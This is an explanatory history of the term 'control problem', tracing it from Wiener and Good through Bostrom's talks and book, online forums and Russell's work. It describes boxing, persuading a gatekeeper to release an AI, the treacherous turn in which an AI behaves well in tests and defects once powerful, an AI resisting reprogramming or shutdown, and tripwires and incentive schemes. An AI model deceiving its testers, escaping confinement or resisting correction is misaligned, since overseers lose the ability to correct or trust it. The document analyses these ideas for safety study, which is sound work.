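# The "control problem": how Nick Bostrom's term became a popular name for AI safety

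## The problem before the book, and the first uses of the name (to 2013)

The control problem is the problem of how to control a superintelligence, a machine so much cleverer than people that they could neither outwit it nor count on switching it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the name in talks by October 2011, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. For a while, many readers used it as a name for all of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. Most researchers now speak of "alignment" instead.

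In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The definition applies regardless of what the intellect runs on. It excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".

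Before anyone spoke of a control problem, the closest thing to a name for AI safety was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, used the term for an AI that reliably acts to benefit humans. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes his early design, which gave the AI the main goal of becoming friendlier and let it refine its idea of friendliness from experience.

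Economists have an older name for a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act on their behalf, but the agent has their own interests and usually knows more about the work. The principal can watch the agent or tie pay to results, but both remedies require the principal to tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the agent gets cleverer.

### Wiener, Good and the purpose in the machine

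The worry is at least half a century older than Bostrom's name for it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, set it out in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed to checkers programs, which could already review past games and adjust the weight they gave to each feature of the board. After ten to twenty hours of play, they beat the people who had programmed them.

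Wiener worried partly about speed, because a machine that works faster than its operators can follow may do its damage before they know they need to stop it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. His other concern was that machines would carry out instructions too literally, which he illustrated with folk tales and ghost stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener's modern version was a learning machine that trains on war games to run a real war. If the scoring rules differ from the country's real interests, the machine may win under those rules even as the nation is destroyed.

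Together, these two points lead to Wiener's famous warning. If people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just something that resembles it. Wiener asked for the right purpose because he did not trust that people would be able to switch the machine off.

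Wiener also came close to the economists' problem when he wrote that we should expect disaster wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose that they have only partly communicated. Unlike a dishonest manager, who harms the owner by serving himself, the bottle factory has no interests of its own and ruins its owner by doing what he asked. Wiener's second comparison, to slavery, does involve a conflict of interest. He wrote that slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can have both completely.

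The statistician I. J. Good was considering the same problem at about the same time. In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his better-known version, six years later, he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

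The condition is strange because Good expected the machine to supply the method for its own control, which presupposes that somebody already controls it well enough to get an honest answer. He does not seem to have found the prospect very alarming, since *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. An article at Gizmodo points out that later writers often dropped the condition. For example, when the philosopher David Chalmers quoted the passage in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he stopped just before the condition, although he later spent many pages on how to keep such machines safe.

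### Bostrom in 2003: friendliness as the top goal

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses Yudkowsky's vocabulary to describe most of what Bostrom would later call the control problem. The word "control" appears only once, in a list of technologies that a superintelligence might develop, where it refers to controlling human moods. Bostrom asks for the superintelligence to have "human-friendly motivations".

The argument is that a superintelligence would plan better than people and invent better technology, so the first one might be able to bring about almost any outcome it aimed at and defeat any attempt to stop it. The outcome would therefore depend on its goals, which might not be humane. Its only goal could be to serve humanity, but it could also be to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would turn the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Confining it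 would not be reliable, because even a "fettered superintelligence" that could only exchange text with its handlers might persuade them to release it.

Bostrom cited "preliminary experimental evidence" for that last claim, meaning role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, over online chat, to release him. By Bostrom's later account, the gatekeeper gave in during three of five games. This evidence is thin because there were very few games, the players agreed not to disclose what they had said, and a volunteer in a game has less reason to hold out than someone guarding a real superintelligence. The games do at least show that even a human persuader sometimes succeeds.

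Bostrom therefore argued that designers should make friendliness the top goal, and that it would then stay there. An agent judges each action by how far it furthers the agent's present goals. Suppose its top goal is X, and it considers turning itself into an agent whose top goal is Y. The change would make X less likely, so the agent would judge it a mistake. Bostrom recognized that this reasoning need not hold for people, who often have competing drives and no clear top goal. It does hold for a system with an explicit top goal, and he took this as a reason to build the system that way.

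Bostrom also warned in the paper that the builders might succeed in making a superintelligence that served only themselves, or whoever had paid for it. He wanted at least every human being to have a significant share in its benefits. He concluded that the overall risk looked smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If advanced nanotechnology came first, he argued, humanity would have to survive its military use and then superintelligence as well, whereas a superintelligence that came first could help with the other risks.

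Bostrom's website now describes the paper as being about "what is now called the AI alignment problem". In 2003 the problem had neither name.

### October 2011

The earliest known uses of "the control problem" in this sense are in the titles of two talks Bostrom gave in October 2011. He was an invited speaker at PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of artificial intelligence held in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October, and his talk was titled "Superintelligence: The Control Problem". On 26 October he gave a talk with the same title at Balliol College, Oxford, to Cerberus, the college's society for philosophy, politics and economics. The date and title of the Balliol talk come from *Superintelligence* (2015), a notice that Bostrom's Oxford institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, posted four years after the event. His paper in the journal issue that grew out of the Thessaloniki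 conference, *The superintelligent will* (2012), does not have the name in its title. It is about motivation and instrumental rationality in artificial agents.

Neither the notice nor the conference page gives an abstract. The best guide to what Bostrom meant is what he told the Oxford Transhumanists, a largely undergraduate audience, when he took their questions on 10 October, between the two talks. He was writing a book about what happens when machines reach human-level intelligence. Its questions included how fast superintelligence would follow and how to solve the control problem, which he explained as making sure that a superintelligence does what you want and is safe and beneficial. He treated these two conditions as one, as people still do. But a superintelligence that did exactly what a small group wanted would meet the first and might be very bad for everybody else, which is the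 case his 2003 paper had warned about.

He then divided the possible solutions into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, most obviously by shutting it in a box. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, so that it would choose not to cause harm even if it could. He found no method or combination of methods convincing.

"The control problem" was a broader name than "Friendly AI" because it referred to a task, not a kind of machine, and left open how to accomplish it. Giving an AI good values, which had been the whole of the 2003 proposal, now counted as one class of control, and guarding the AI was another.

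A questioner that evening pointed out that the most promising AI methods were statistical, and that engineers might train a large neural network to human level without understanding it well enough to write any particular goal into it. This would make it hard to follow the 2003 advice to build the machine around an explicit top goal. Bostrom replied by warning about training by example. In his example, an AI that is rewarded whenever people smile will learn to be pleasant and useful while it is weak, but once it is clever enough it may notice that paralysing their facial muscles produces more smiles. Testing would not catch this, because all the tests would take place while the system was still too limited to think of it.

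Bostrom had also changed his view of how quickly superintelligence should be developed. In 2003 he had called for speed with care, but by 2011 he saw no reason to go any faster than the world was already going. Asked why anyone should try to build a superintelligence at all, he answered that nobody should at present. He said a sane species would first solve the control problem, spend some time checking that it had not fooled itself, and then perhaps build one.

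Whether Bostrom coined the name remains unsettled. The words themselves are older. In 1960 Wiener described the subject of his earlier book *Cybernetics* as "the problems of control and communication" in organisms and machines, and engineers routinely work on control problems. On 10 October Bostrom used the phrase without presenting it as new, which is equally consistent with his colleagues already using it and with his having put it together for the book.

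### Two classes of method

Bostrom's division into two classes had a precursor in Chalmers's 2010 article, which sorted the possible safeguards into internal constraints, which concern how an AI is built, and external constraints, which concern its relations with people. One external constraint was to keep the AI away from the world until people had verified that it was benign. Chalmers counted limits on an AI's cognitive abilities as internal constraints, together with its values, whereas Bostrom put every limit on what an AI can do in the same class as confining it to a box.

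Chalmers also pointed out that the problem assumes Hume was right that values are independent of intelligence, so that a highly intelligent system could have any goals. Bostrom's paperclip-maker example depends on this view. If Kant was right instead, and full rationality brings morality with it, an intelligence explosion might also bring a morality explosion. There would then be much less to control, though it would be harder to make the machine keep the values its designers had chosen. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. He also discussed an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replied that a system much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey their laws.

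Chalmers mentioned and set aside one internal constraint, an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. He doubted that this solution would last, since somebody would eventually build an autonomous AI. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all at Oxford, devoted a full paper to the idea. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an "Oracle AI" as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Both halves of the later scheme appear in the paper's setup. Its starting point is the danger of a powerful system with "possibly flawed goals or motivation systems", and since solving that in general had proved harder than expected, they turned to a machine with less scope to act. They examined various methods of controlling it and found problems with them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.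 The 2003 discussion of persuasion suggests one reason, since an oracle's answers can influence whoever reads them.

In December 2012 Bostrom presented the scheme to researchers who were trying to build general AI, at a conference in Oxford. IEET, a think tank he had co-founded, posted the recording on its website and gave his title as *The SuperIntelligence Control Problem* (2013), which again included the name. Elektor's report of the talk, *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?* (2013), calls the two classes capability control and "motivational control". The second label was evidently not yet fixed, or the reporter did not think it important, because Bostrom had used "motivation selection" the year before and would use it again in the book.

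According to that report, he thought every method had its weakness. Programming good behaviour in directly looked unpromising to him because human values are too "fragile and complex" for code. He had more hope for a system that acquires values over time, as children do, though nobody really knows how children do it. He wanted more research on this, and told the audience that nothing yet came close to a guaranteed solution. Elektor, an electronics magazine, ran its report on the "superintelligence control problem" in July 2013, a year before the book came out.

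## What Bostrom meant by the control problem (2014)

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build their nests. Most of the flock flies off to look for an egg, while two or three stay behind to work out how to tame an owl. They fear that the others will come back before they have solved "the control problem". In the preface, Bostrom defines this as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He expected people to get only one chance at it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

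His reasons fill the first eight chapters. Two were already in his 2003 paper: the first superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to stop, and its goals might not be humane. The book adds that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reason to gather resources and remove threats, so even a machine built to calculate the digits of pi might destroy humanity. Bostrom presented this as a plausible default outcome, not a certainty, and warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong. Chapter 9, "The control problem", is about how to avoid that outcome.

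### Two agency problems

Bostrom treats the matter as one of delegation, with two principal-agent problems. One is that the scientists and programmers who work on a project might neglect the interests of its sponsor, who could be a single person or all of humanity, or even sabotage the project. Employers already know how to manage this risk with background checks, careful record-keeping and independent auditors. But these precautions take time and money, and people who think their project is in a race may skimp on them.

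The other principal-agent problem is between the project and the superintelligence it builds. It arises mainly once the system is running, and Bostrom thought it would need new techniques.

A fine that deters an ordinary employee can fail against a cleverer agent, as an invented example shows. Suppose an employee gains 100 by cheating and pays a fine of 600 if an audit catches him. If he has a 20% chance of being caught, he pays 120 on average, so cheating loses him 20. A cleverer agent who cuts that chance to 1% pays 6 on average and gains 94. The principal could deter this agent by raising the fine above 10,000, but only if the agent cares about fines and the principal can still collect them, and neither may be true of a superintelligence.

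Readers have disagreed about whether "the control problem" means both of these problems or only the one with the AI. Katja Grace (2014) uses it for both in *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group. The legal scholar John Danaher, in a commentary on IEET's website, uses it only for the problem with the AI. The book supports both readings. In the main text, Bostrom asks how a sponsor can ensure that a project produces a superintelligence that would realize the sponsor's goals, and he divides "this control problem" into the two agency problems. In an exhibit on the next page, however, he uses the name only for the problem between the project and its system.

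The narrower meaning fits the rest of the book better. It matches the definition in the preface, and in the chapter's opening summary Bostrom calls the control problem "the unique principal–agent problem" that comes with creating a superintelligent agent. All the methods the chapter discusses are ways of controlling the AI, not its programmers.

Neither reading makes "the control problem" a name for the whole field. At the end of the chapter, Bostrom calls it "the agency problem at the heart of AI safety", though a reader could easily mistake this central problem for the entire field.

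### Why good behaviour in tests is not enough

Bostrom argued that engineers could not make sure a superintelligence was safe in the usual way, by testing it, releasing it gradually and stopping if something goes wrong. An AI with quite different goals from its makers' will behave as well in tests as one that shares their goals, if it is clever enough to realize that they would otherwise change it or shut it down. The makers therefore cannot tell from good behaviour which of the two they have built. The AI might then cooperate while it is weak and openly pursue its own goals once nobody can stop it, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

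The AI need not have planned this from the start. Like the AI in Bostrom's 2011 example about smiles, it may behave well only because it has not yet thought of a more drastic way to reach its goal. Such an AI would not be deceiving anyone in early tests, but the tests would still be a poor guide to what it would do when it had more options.

He also described how a whole industry might come to believe that smarter AI is safer, because driverless cars and military robots had fewer accidents as they became smarter. Bostrom accepted that this could be true of weak systems but thought it would stop being true at some point. By his argument, tests are still useful, since a system too limited to understand its situation cannot fake its results, and he recommended testing at stages well short of superintelligence. But developers could not rely on a good record from those stages when they built something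 much smarter.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Since testing would not show whether the system was safe, Bostrom wanted a control method in place before it became superintelligent. He described eight methods, four in each of the two classes he had outlined in his 2011 and 2012 talks. The capability control methods are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Boxing means confining the AI so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels. Its builders can deny it physical equipment, keep it off the internet, or allow it only to answer yes or no. Bostrom thought physical confinement was a good extra precaution, because it is easy to combine with other methods and unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. But the AI has to communicate with people to be useful, and it may be able to fool them. Builders might also trust the box too much.

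Incentive methods give the AI reasons to cooperate whatever its final goals are. Bostrom compares this to a charitable foundation that has grown more powerful than its founder. Even if the foundation abandons the founder's cause, it will obey the law to avoid fines and treat its staff decently to keep them. An AI might similarly have to get along with other powerful agents. But this depends on a balance of power, because the law cannot restrain an agent stronger than everyone who might enforce it.

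The AI's builders could also reward it themselves. In Bostrom's most detailed scheme, the AI's final goal is to receive tokens, secret strings of numbers that its builders give it at a steady rate. The first token provides 99% of all the value the AI could ever get, the second provides 99% of what is left, and so on. The next token therefore always accounts for almost all the value the AI can still get. Bostrom supposes that the AI has at least a 2% risk of losing that token if it rebels and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates.

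The AI can expect slightly more from cooperating than from rebelling. Suppose the most it could ever get is 1, and losing a token ends the supply. If it cooperates, the next token alone is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 to it. If it rebels, it can expect at most 0.98, even if success would also bring it every later token. It therefore cooperates, but only if it trusts people to keep giving it tokens. The builders must also be able to judge whether its work really serves their interests, the same difficulty a principal has with any expert.

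Bostrom also described "anthropic capture", in which an AI suspects that it is living in a computer simulation and behaves well in case whoever runs the simulation rewards good behaviour. He thought this could restrain an AI with modest goals but would have less effect on one that wanted as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could make far more paperclips if its world was real, so it would base its decisions mainly on that possibility.

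Stunting means limiting the AI's intelligence or information, for example by running it on slow hardware. An AI that is stunted too little may still be clever enough to overcome its limits, while one that is stunted too much is ordinary software and leaves somebody else free to build a superintelligence. Restricting the AI to facts about one subject, such as chemistry, would not be reliable either, because a superintelligence might use those facts to infer a great deal about the rest of the world.

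A tripwire is an automatic test that shuts the system down if it finds signs of danger, such as a sudden jump in ability or a change in the AI's goals. Bostrom considered tripwires important during development but doubted that they would contain a full superintelligence. They are also useless if impatient managers switch the system back on. The most powerful kind would inspect the AI's plans for any intention to deceive, but that requires a system whose workings people can read. Bostrom noted that neural networks, which the leading AI companies later used to build their systems, are sometimes too opaque for this, and he suggested that this might be a reason to avoid them.

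At the start of chapter 12, Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He argues that unless people mean to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they will eventually have to depend on what it wants. Grace compared these methods to slowing down AI research, since they gain time until someone less careful builds an unrestrained system. She thought this might be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI could still do useful work or help the world reach a more stable situation.

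### Shaping what the AI wants

Motivation selection also has four methods. The most obvious is direct specification, in which programmers write down the rules the AI must follow or the outcome it should pursue. Bostrom's example of such rules is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The law does not define harm or specify how a robot should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. Human laws are also vague, but judges and juries ignore readings that the lawmakers obviously did not intend.

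The difficulty remains when programmers name an outcome as the goal. If the goal is to maximize pleasure, they must define pleasure in code, which may first require solving old problems in the philosophy of mind. An AI with a slightly wrong definition might fill the universe with computations that feel nothing.

Domesticity means giving the AI a modest goal, such as answering questions while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. Such a goal should be easier to specify than everything people value. The programmers still have to define what counts as a small effect, and an AI that measures effects differently than they do will make bad trade-offs. Bostrom saw domesticity as a natural partner for boxing, because a confined AI is safer if it also has no reason to escape.

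Under indirect normativity, the programmers specify a process for finding the right goal and leave the AI to carry it out, including much of the philosophical work. They might tell it to do what people would have wanted if they had thought "long and hard" about it. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, warned that a small mistake in the process could be devastating. In the book review *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, the philosopher Paul Thorn added that the AI would need sound standards for what to believe. Otherwise it might follow the process faithfully and reach the wrong answer because it misunderstood the world.

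Augmentation starts with an agent whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human, and makes it more intelligent. This avoids having to write human values from scratch, but the process might corrupt the agent's motives, and Danaher noted that it might also exaggerate existing flaws. The method doesn't help anyone building an entirely new AI.

Timing is a problem whichever method the builders choose. Bostrom pointed out that a simple AI may be unable to represent an idea like happiness, while an AI clever enough to understand it may already resist any change to its goals. He did not rank the eight methods, because some work well together and others exclude each other. A weak safeguard may be worth including if it is easy to add, and a strong one may be a bad choice if it rules out several others.

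### Three objections

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom Grace quotes, thought people would simply reprogram an AI if they did not like its decisions. As far as he knew, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. He found it hard to imagine engineers building an AI that nobody could alter, and did not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable.

Bostrom had an answer to this in his 2003 argument that an agent will protect its present goals and so has a reason to resist reprogramming. Kelly was right that reprogramming works on weak systems, and Bostrom agreed. They disagreed about whether people would notice the fault in time to correct it.

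In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar made a more careful argument for optimism. He accepted that nobody had solved the control problem but thought it rational to expect a solution, just as people expect better batteries without knowing how to make them. He thought Bostrom had shown that a superintelligence bent on human extinction would be hard to stop, but not that progress in AI was likely to produce one.

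Agar expected machines to become capable of acting in the world only gradually. His example was IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not have made and carried out a plan to visit any of the cities it could name. He expected early AI agents to be similarly clumsy, so their bad behaviour would be easy to spot and programmers could correct them much as parents correct children. He also expected that many AI agents developing together would restrain one another.

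AI agents have arrived gradually, and developers have had many chances to correct them, which supports Agar's case. The best reply is Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn. Correcting agents removes the faults developers can see, but it also rewards any agent clever enough to hide its remaining faults. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require an AI that sets out to exterminate people, since an AI that only needs their resources could wipe them out too. Agar's case is strongest if progress stays slow enough for people to learn from each generation of AI before the next arrives.

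In *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), Hanson argues that law matters more than values, comparing living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees do not much care whether the locals share their values, as long as the locals respect property and keep the peace. If robots used the same law among themselves as they did with people, he argued, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Sharing the law would give robots a reason to keep it even when people are too weak to enforce it, which Chalmers's reply to Hanson, discussed earlier, had not allowed for.

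Bostrom answers that the arrangement needs several AIs of roughly equal strength, and that one might pull ahead of the others. Even if none did, each would use its share of power for its own purposes. He compares this to endowing a foundation and letting a random word generator choose its mission, which would not threaten the species but would waste the money. Hanson would accept some of that waste in return for peace. The two mainly disagree about whether a balance of power is likely to last.

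### How far the comparison with economics goes

Employers can count on most people wanting money, and economists take such motives as given when they study how to arrange pay and supervision. An AI has no particular motives until its builders give it some, on purpose or by accident. Bostrom acknowledged that this makes incentives hard to set, because builders who do not know what an AI wants cannot tell how large a reward would keep it loyal. But unlike employers, who can only choose among applicants, builders can try to choose an AI's goals.

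*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that in economic theory, different goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. Information that the agent has and the principal lacks is just as important. If both had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made the agent serve the principal's interests despite their different goals. But Bostrom's superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to enforce such a contract.

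This became a point of dispute in 2019, over a different account of AI risk. The researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson objected that the large economic literature on agency gives little reason to expect such enormous losses from delegation. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if...* that agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's conclusion therefore depended on institutions or rivals being able to stop powerful AIs, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

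For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the principal-agent literature and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows every action open to the agent, whereas Bostrom feared that a superintelligence would do something its makers had never thought of. Because such models exclude this danger by assumption, they cannot show that it is unlikely. Carlier and Davidson doubted that adding it would teach much, because the result would follow almost directly from the modeller's assumptions. A commenter disagreed, arguing that principals in ordinary life also fail to foresee things and that simple models can still be useful.

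Economists' work on incomplete contracts has been more helpful. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare an AI's reward function, which scores its possible actions, to an employment contract. A perfect contract would cover every action in every situation, but nobody can write one, because people cannot think of everything and some things are too hard to describe or check. Programmers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons. When a contract between people has a gap, courts and shared customs help fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI that could fill gaps in the same way, which resembles Bostrom's point about judges and juries.

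They were more confident about applying this to existing systems than to a superintelligence. One established result is that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can make an agent neglect work that is hard to measure, so weaker rewards are sometimes better. This applies to AI systems that simply pursue a flawed reward. For an AI that could resist changes to its goals, their ideas were more speculative. For example, people might have to compensate such an AI for accepting a new goal, as they would compensate a contractor for changing the terms of a deal.

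Recent work mostly applies the framework to AI agents already in use. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it for groups of AI agents that have private information and may pursue different goals from the person they work for. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) concludes that the ultimate principal is always a human, who may be liable when such agents cause harm. That gives the human a reason to be careful, but does not by itself give the AI one. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that agency theory helps describe the difficulty of making AI agents reliable and safe, but that the usual legal and economic remedies might not work on them. Bostrom had expected the same of superintelligence.

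## How the name spread: forums, research essays and Stuart Russell's book (2014-2019)

The book's first organized readers met online. When *Superintelligence* came out in the United States, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, set up a reading group. *MIRI’s September Newsletter* (2014), by MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, invited supporters to join. Katja Grace ran the group on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started in 2009. Her announcement, *superintelligence reading group* (2014), scheduled a post every Monday from 15 September, each covering about half a chapter, with summaries for people who had not done the reading. At one topic a week, the group would have finished its 29 topics on 30 March 2015. The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, repeated the invitation.

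Interest faded as the weeks went on. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists 233 comments on the first post, 114 on the fifth, and 52 on the post for the eighteenth topic, which the group had reached by January 2015.

The group reached the control problem in December. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, readers were already using the name as an ordinary term. Someone asked whether the control problem had any solutions besides Bostrom's two classes, and one reader suggested fear as a third, arguing that goals attract an agent while fears repel it. Bostrom would presumably have counted fear as part of what an AI wants. A political scientist made the more basic objection that the other commenters kept writing "we" and "us" as if everyone who built AI would be similarly careful, when rival states would be racing each other and security agencies within one country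 would be keeping secrets from one another.

Newspapers spread the worry about AI more than the term "control problem", and their headlines carried warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, records that Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014 and that Hawking told the BBC in December that it could end the human race. The press debate over Bostrom's book was mostly about when superintelligence might arrive. In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's survey data in *MIT Technology Review*, citing his own survey of AI researchers. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe answered in the same magazine that the book did not depend on superintelligence being near. They wrote that it mattered because it explained why a superintelligence could do great harm and why people should start work on the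 problem early.

### r/ControlProblem

The name was most visible on the Reddit forum r/ControlProblem. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the forum's creation to 29 August 2015 and gives its full title as "The Artificial General Intelligence Control Problem", but does not name its founders. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, so the title already covered more than Bostrom's superintelligence.

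The forum's sidebar defines the control problem as the question of how to ensure that future advanced AI will be beneficial to humanity. It lists "Superintelligence", "AI Safety" and the "Alignment Problem" among other terms for the same subject. It recommends the AI Alignment Forum, a site for researchers, for the latest technical work "on the control problem".

This definition is wider than the one in Bostrom's preface. A superintelligence that always obeyed a dictator would be under control but might not benefit the rest of humanity. Bostrom had encouraged the wider reading in 2011, when his explanation to the Oxford Transhumanists covered both conditions.

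People who know the field notice the difference between the narrow and broad senses of the term. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory of places to discuss AI safety, lists r/ControlProblem as the main subreddit on the subject but notes that it is "not limited to the narrow sense of the control problem".

In its rules, the forum asks newcomers to read at least one introduction before posting, especially if they think they have solved the problem or want to dismiss it, and forbids political propaganda and random output from AI models. A copy of the front page from late 2024 or soon after shows 21,816 subscribers. On that page, a film-maker asks for realistic ways an AI catastrophe might begin, another user compares when well-known figures expect general AI, and a third discusses whether people who work on AI safety should postpone dating.

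One post on the same page is about the control problem in Bostrom's sense. Its writer points out that a chatbot told "Don't be an ass!" does not explain that it is not a donkey, and asks why a much cleverer program would turn the universe into paperclips if today's programs can already see past the literal meaning of an instruction. This is a fair objection to the folk tales Wiener used, in which the trouble comes from taking a wish too literally. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument allows for an AI that understands what people meant and has no reason to care. Chatbots show that machines can learn what people mean, but not that a machine will keep acting on it once it is powerful.

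### Narrower uses: Dewey in 2015, Bostrom in 2017

Researchers were narrowing the term's meaning even as the forum widened it. In November 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, posted part of Daniel Dewey's essay *Three Areas of Research on the Superintelligence Control Problem* (2015), which MIRI's newsletter had recommended. Dewey joined the funder Open Philanthropy that year and became its program officer for risks from advanced AI.

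Dewey starts from a risk that Bostrom had also described, that a superintelligence will take the resources people need and use them for its own task. Dewey calls the problem of "understanding and managing these risks" the superintelligence control problem. He leaves out the dangers that an oppressive government might use superintelligent systems for violence and that the economic transition might go badly. He thinks these have more in common with autonomous weapons and unemployment, and are worth studying separately.

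The added word "superintelligence" was useful because it distinguished the term from control problems in engineering. But the risk Dewey placed outside the control problem is less separate from it than he suggested, because a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first has a reason to do less safety work.

Bostrom took up this connection in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a talk whose slides are on the Future of Life Institute's website. The slides are undated, but the institute filed them under January 2017, the month of its conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. They list three things to solve to make a good outcome likely: intelligence, "scalable control" and the governance of AI. Their technical research topics include how to infer goals from behaviour, make AI systems interpretable, and build systems that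 accept correction.

Most of the talk is about whether AI developers should publish their work. Bostrom estimated that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything. A smaller lead makes it harder for one group to keep all the benefits of AI, but it also leaves less time to be careful. If an AI system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, a developer with a two-year lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead cannot, unless its rival also waits. A developer with a small lead can also fall behind if its safe system performs worse at first than an unsafe one.

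Bostrom added a third way that openness could end in disaster. At some level of technology, any small group of competent people might be able to destroy the world, no matter what everyone else did afterwards. If that is true of advanced AI, sharing it with everyone would be fatal even if every copy did exactly what its owner wanted.

He therefore recommended openness "for now", with the leading groups preparing to pool their research later, withhold results until they were safe to share, and make credible promises to share the benefits. His book *Superintelligence* had sometimes stretched the control problem to cover the people who run a project as well as the machine they build. By 2017, as the talk shows, he treated managing the people as a separate problem, called governance, and control as mainly a technical one. The political scientist in the reading group had asked for a similar distinction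 two years earlier.

### Russell's problem of control

The name reached a general audience again in October 2019, when Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell had co-written the leading AI textbook and had led the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley since 2016. In their 2016 reply to Etzioni, he and Dafoe had credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

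Russell thinks AI research has been pursuing the wrong goal. In what he calls the standard model, engineers give a machine an objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. The machine treats the objective as complete and certain, but people always leave something out. If they ask for less acid in the oceans and forget to mention oxygen, a powerful enough machine might use up the oxygen in the air. Russell argues that this flaw doesn't depend on superintelligence and already exists in the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, since an algorithm that maximizes clicks can do better by changing its users into people who click more predictably.

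Wiener had concluded that people must check the purpose before they put it into the machine. Russell's answer is to stop putting in a fixed purpose. He proposes three principles:

1. A machine should have no aim except to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It should start out unsure what people prefer.
3. What it learns about their preferences should come, in the end, from how they behave.

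Unlike Asimov's laws, these principles are instructions for engineers, not rules built into the machine. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. He also wants the machine to give every logically possible preference at least a tiny probability. A machine that started out certain that nobody cares about coral reefs could never learn otherwise, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero.

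Russell models the result as an assistance game. A person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences as fully as possible, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine has to infer them from what the person does, and the person, knowing this, has a reason to act in ways that reveal them.

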